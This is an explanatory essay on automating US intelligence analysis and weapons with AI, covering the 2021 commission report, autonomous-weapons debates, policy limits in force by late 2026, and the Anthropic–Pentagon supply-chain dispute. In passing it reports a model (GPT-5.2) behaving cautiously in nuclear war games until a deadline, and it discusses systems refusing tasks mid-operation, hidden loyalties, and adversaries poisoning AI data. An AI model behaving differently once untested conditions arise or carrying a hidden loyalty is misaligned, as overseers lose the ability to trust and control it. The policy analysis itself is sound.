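In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on the technology, told American intelligence agencies to automate each stage of their work "to the greatest extent possible". The commission's *AI and the Future of National Intelligence* describes how this would work. Software would process all available data before any analyst reviewed it. Reports would go out at machine speed, in formats that other agencies' systems could process without human help. The agencies would later join their processes into one continuous pipeline of analysis. In the missile example, software would translate the engineers' call, match it with the photograph of the launch site and send the result to other agencies, perhaps before an analyst had looked at either.

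The commission's best argument is that sensors produce more data than analysts can read, and an analyst can't question an important report without reading it. The commission also warned that adversaries were adopting AI quickly, which could make American agencies easier to deceive and their sources easier to expose.

The commission wanted to pair the software with human judgement and didn't propose abolishing analysts. But analysts would come in near the end, after the software had selected what they would review. Sending out reports without manual handling could also remove the coordination stage, where colleagues can now object. The commission wanted the agencies to be ready for AI by 2025, but in mid-2026 analysts were still waiting hours or days for other agencies' comments.

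Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, want the United States to lead in developing "empowered military AI", which would make lethal decisions on its own. They argue that critics confuse the claim that armies shouldn't build such systems with the claim that they can't. People tire, forget and get emotional, and Hill and Gerras see no reason why machines should stop improving at the human level. They also think keeping a human in the loop is unrealistic in a fast war, and quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." They expect that approvals would pile up and overloaded officers would take risky shortcuts.

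Hill and Gerras would require AI systems to beat the best human experts in simulations of complex, uncertain battles. In their view, if the systems still failed after decades of work and hundreds of billions of dollars, the military should conclude that the sceptics were right.

Such tests could settle whether software is better at intercepting missiles. They would be much less useful for policy, because a simulated battle can't show whether the war was worth fighting. Tests can also miss behavior that appears only in situations the testers didn't think of. In Payne's nuclear games, for example, GPT-5.2 seemed cautious until it faced a deadline. The argument for automating to gain speed is also weaker for policy, because most intelligence estimates aren't urgent.

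### Dividing the work by task

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University who studies intelligence, thinks agencies badly need AI but should use it to support their staff. According to a summary of her argument by the Hoover Institution, where she is a fellow, AI can find hidden patterns in the huge amount of public data now available, and its promise lies in "augmenting human intelligence collectors and analysts, not replacing them". The proposed reforms would add people with new skills by creating an agency for open-source intelligence and making it easier to recruit scientists and engineers.

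Schlickenmaier, the former CIA analyst, is more interested in changing how intelligence work is done than in protecting its present form. He thinks current processes can't keep up with what policymakers want, so he proposes investments and policy changes to bring about six forms of "software-defined intelligence". Canter's stage-by-stage plan for action officers is a more detailed attempt to decide which tasks should stay with people.

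The evidence that AI can do the work is strong for translation and well-defined forecasts but weak for judging a hostile leader's intentions, which supports dividing the work between AI and people. But if people keep a task only because they do it better, managers will have a reason to take it away whenever the models improve. The CIA already plans to have software help draft key judgements.

A ministry could instead keep people in posts where someone needs to be able to object. The lawyer who reviews the radar sale might be slower than a model and miss more clauses, but she can refuse to sign, complain to an inspector general or resign. That reason for keeping her still holds as software improves, but keeping a slower reviewer becomes more expensive, so the ministry would have to decide which few posts are worth the expense.

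### Forbidding some functions

In *A.I. Joe*, written around early 2024, the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen asks the United States to pledge not to develop or deploy autonomous weapons and to support a treaty against them. It also wants a law allowing only humans to launch nuclear weapons, a ban on battlefield deepfakes, and no money for military AI beyond the existing Pentagon budget.

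The group belongs to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition with slightly narrower demands. The coalition would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and restrict the rest, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wants much the same.

Public Citizen argues that it is immoral to let a machine decide to kill, because this dehumanises the people it targets and makes killing easier to tolerate. It also argues that autonomous weapons could fail in situations their designers didn't foresee, which are common on a battlefield. A driverless car in San Francisco, for example, once drove into wet concrete and got stuck. Public Citizen adds that American drones killed at least hundreds of civilians because of bad intelligence and circumstance rather than misfires.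 Giving the drones more autonomy wouldn't improve the intelligence. Swarms would be even harder to supervise, because the machines would react to one another in ways their operators hadn't expected.

Thomas Hammes, a researcher at the US National Defense University, replies that autonomous weapons are the moral choice. He thinks few things are less ethical than sending citizens to war without the weapons they need to win. His argument assumes that autonomous weapons make victory more likely, which is partly the technical question that Public Citizen disputes.

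Public Citizen is also worried about software that only recommends targets. It cites reports that an Israeli system called the Gospel produced far more targets in Gaza than the army had previously been able to find, and that people spent little time approving each one. But none of Public Citizen's main recommendations would restrict such a system. The Gospel isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person approves every strike, so a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't make those approvals any more careful.

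### Does rivalry leave no choice?

Hill and Gerras argue that China and Russia will build empowered military AI whatever the United States does, because each will fear falling behind. The Pentagon included a version of this argument in its targeting doctrine, which it revised without announcement in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a new chapter in which the Pentagon foresees AI starting an action while people monitor it. The chapter cites the speed of war and adversaries' progress as reasons American forces may need "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

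A simple game with invented scores shows when this reasoning works. Two rival states each decide whether to automate a task. The table gives one state's score, and c is the number of points that state loses through its automated system's uncaught mistakes.

| | Rival holds back | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 | 1 |
| We automate | 4 − c | 2 − c |

If the hidden loss from automating, c, is zero, each state does better by automating whatever its rival does. Both therefore automate and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back. If c is more than 1, holding back is better whatever the rival does. Rivalry therefore forces a state to automate only if the hidden loss is small, and that depends on the task. The loss may be tiny for sorting satellite photographs and large for judging whether an enemy will back down. A frightened government is likely to underestimate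 it, because it can see its rival's new system but not its own uncaught mistakes.

The public evidence about China's armed forces is patchy. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a Georgetown University study, examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020. The purchases included tools for intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment would need maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition for unmanned vehicles. These were specific tools for a wide range of tasks, much like what the Pentagon was buying, and did not amount to an automated general staff. The contracts show what officers wanted to buy but not how well it worked, and they predate today's LLMs.

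Hill and Gerras suggest three motives for China and Russia to automate their militaries: shrinking populations, distrust of their own soldiers, and fear of the United States. This is their own reasoning, and they cite no documents showing that either government thinks this way. The population argument looks weak for China in the near future, because the country has more than 800 million people of working age and only about two million active military personnel.

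A more plausible reason for China to automate is distrust of its soldiers, since automated forces would be less likely to turn against a dictator. But automating for this reason would benefit China's rulers at home, and the United States wouldn't become safer by copying them. A democracy would have good reason not to do so, because soldiers who can refuse orders help protect it against a coup.

Chinese military writing gives a different motive. For about a decade, official media have complained of commanders who can't assess a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. China last fought a major war in 1979, so few of its officers have experienced one. An army that doubts its officers' judgement has a reason to want software that helps them decide. This is the best reason to think China might automate staff work as well as drones,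 but it doesn't show that an army with more experienced officers should do the same.

China is reportedly training in how to corrupt an enemy's data and algorithms. That makes it riskier for American agencies to remove the people who might notice such tampering, even though the 2021 commission thought adversaries' AI made it urgent for the agencies to adopt their own.

Rivals have also agreed to limits before. Hill and Gerras say that moral objections have a dismal record of stopping new weapons, and that governments have more success limiting weapons once both sides have them. But in 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments gave up little that they wanted in either case. Agreement would be harder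 on battlefield AI, because both sides expect it to be useful and neither can easily inspect the other's systems.

Hill and Gerras want both the weapons and arms control. They expect that arms control won't prevent the weapons, but think it could prevent a costly arms race and the spread of systems with no safety controls. They think the United States can lead arms control talks only if it has the weapons itself.

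### The dangers of adopting AI slowly

Delay could do harm even without a rival. The 2021 commission told agencies to weigh the technical risks of new systems against the substantial risks of not keeping pace. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, the agencies could fail altogether if they don't adopt AI successfully. Minab is some evidence of this, since the school might have survived if software had passed the analyst's reported note about the site to the main targeting database.

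Slow agencies could also lose their readers to chatbots, so an agency that refused to automate could lose its influence on policy anyway.

The greatest danger may be that slow adoption of AI suddenly gives way to a rush. Steckler expects political and bureaucratic barriers to fall early in a total war. A ministry that had avoided AI until then would be buying systems in a hurry from suppliers it couldn't judge, without the knowledge of AI's weaknesses that years of testing would have given it. This is a reason to learn about AI early, which a ministry can do without cutting any posts. It could run a model alongside its analysts for a year, compare their mistakes, and keep both the model and the analysts.

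### The limits in December 2026

| Rule or process | Force | Weapons | Analysis and staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Binds the Pentagon, which can revise it | Yes | No |
| Commitments on nuclear launch | Mostly policy statements | Yes | In part, through warning and advice to the president |
| Presidential memorandum of June 2026 | Binds national security agencies | Yes | Yes, mainly to speed up adoption |
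| Defence and intelligence authorisation acts for 2026 | Law | Yes | Yes, mainly through assessments and standards |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No agreed rules yet | Yes | No |

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in 2023. The 2023 version requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also sets rules for realistic testing and senior review. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, so the amount of human control depends largely on what officials consider appropriate.

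Public Citizen cites a review by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, which called the directive serious but found gaps in it. Officials can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and the Pentagon wouldn't say whether they had ever done so. The directive doesn't apply to the CIA or other agencies outside the Pentagon. Because it covers weapon systems, it also doesn't apply to an intelligence estimate written by AI, even one that leads to war.

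President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by the White House on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, quotes the aim of adopting AI systems that "respect the chain of command". That phrase would exclude a weapon with a secret loyalty to its manufacturer, but it doesn't settle what a weapon should do if the person at the top of the chain gives an unlawful order. The memorandum does require all use of AI to be consistent with the Constitution and civil liberties, and it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for this.

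*Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum also covers the intelligence agencies and replaces a Biden administration memorandum and its associated guidance. That guidance, issued in October 2024, had prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI without adequately warning the reader. This was an unusually direct limit on automated analysis, though it required only a label, not a human author. New policies for AI in national security systems were due within 90 days and could restore the rule. The privacy group EPIC is sceptical of the memorandum's other protections and accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

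The revised targeting doctrine has a similar gap. It warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but according to NDTV it doesn't supply them. Such guidelines would matter most for targeting staffs, because their analysis can lead to a strike.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" would extend the promise beyond the launch itself, to an early-warning officer in Petrov's position and the analysts who tell the president what an attack means. But the promise would still allow software to write the warning if a person passed it on.

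A later president can change such a policy. Members of Congress from both parties proposed a bill forbidding any automated system from launching a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it hadn't become law when Public Citizen wrote. Congress then included a weaker statement in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which says that AI shouldn't compromise the principle that people carry out a president's nuclear decisions. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons and included no way to check whether either side kept to it.

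The annual authorisation acts cover more office work. In December 2025, President Trump signed the defence act for 2026, which includes the intelligence act. Congress told the Pentagon to create a team to assess the AI models it uses and a committee to study much more advanced AI. The intelligence provisions cover how agencies buy, test and secure their systems. These measures apply to a model that drafts legal advice as well as one that guides a drone. However, they work mainly through assessments and standards, and an agency could meet every standard while cutting the post of the last person who disagreed with the model. Senators have also introduced a bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

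Talks at the United Nations concern only weapons and take place under a 1980 convention that already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

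The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an "instrument" and to recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop". Most countries wanted binding rules, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were opposed.

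In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the mandate a "significant achievement" and says a binding agreement is still possible. The Red Cross called the mandate a missed opportunity. Campaigners could still turn to the General Assembly, where one country can't block the majority, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons might not join a treaty negotiated there.

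Existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons even without a new treaty. A treaty would probably have little effect on software like Maven or Lavender, because an officer approves each target.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That July the company signed a $200 million contract, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

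Neither restriction kept Claude out of ordinary intelligence or staff work. Claude could also help find targets, as it did in Maven, if people made the final decision. But the restriction on surveillance did cover assembling profiles of citizens, which is a job for intelligence analysts.

In explaining the two limits, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI wasn't reliable enough to control weapons without people. On surveillance, he was concerned that AI could combine scattered information, some of which the government can legally buy, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A rule that permits "all lawful uses" offers little protection if lawmakers haven't yet considered what AI makes possible.

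The talks collapsed in early 2026. In February President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and Trump tried to stop every federal agency from using Claude. On 4 March Hegseth sent the company two notices, under separate laws, designating it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The designation allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and prevented contractors from using it in Pentagon work. But American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

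The government objects that a private company shouldn't decide what the military may do. Hegseth said Anthropic had to allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. A good democratic argument supports this position, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier's management. A commander also needs to know that a system won't refuse a task in the middle of an operation.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, put the objection more practically in a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, so companies that make weapons couldn't rely on Claude. This conflicts with Anthropic's claim that it had dropped all but two of its restrictions. Michael may have been thinking of the company's earlier terms.

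President Trump's June memorandum extended the Pentagon's position to other suppliers. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. New contracts must also stop suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Germany had a similar worry about Palantir, and any government would want assurance that a supplier couldn't switch off its command system during a war. A limit that both sides have written into a contract is different, because the customer knows about it before relying on the product.

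Anthropic challenged the two notices in separate courts and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation violated the company's right to free speech. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. She also found no basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

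On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent uses that the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the company's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant, because the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

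The majority's reasoning could also affect law-following AI, because a model that refuses unlawful orders has built-in restrictions. Under this reading, a supplier's good motive for adding them wouldn't protect the supplier. The government could avoid the problem by commissioning such a model itself, but it would then decide which of its own orders the model could refuse.

The case also shows that one supplier can do little to limit how the Pentagon uses AI. The Pentagon can turn to other companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, so Anthropic's refusal limited only what the Pentagon could do with Claude. Several companies would have to insist on the same limits to have much effect on policy, and the June memorandum gives each of them a commercial reason not to.

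On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, and that Hegseth did not give it the required notice and chance to respond. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

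The court hadn't announced a decision by late November, so the September ruling, which leaves Claude available to the rest of the federal government, still stood. Even if Anthropic wins, the court will have decided only whether the Pentagon may blacklist a company for its restrictions. The Pentagon could still buy another company's model for the two uses Anthropic refused, if they were lawful.
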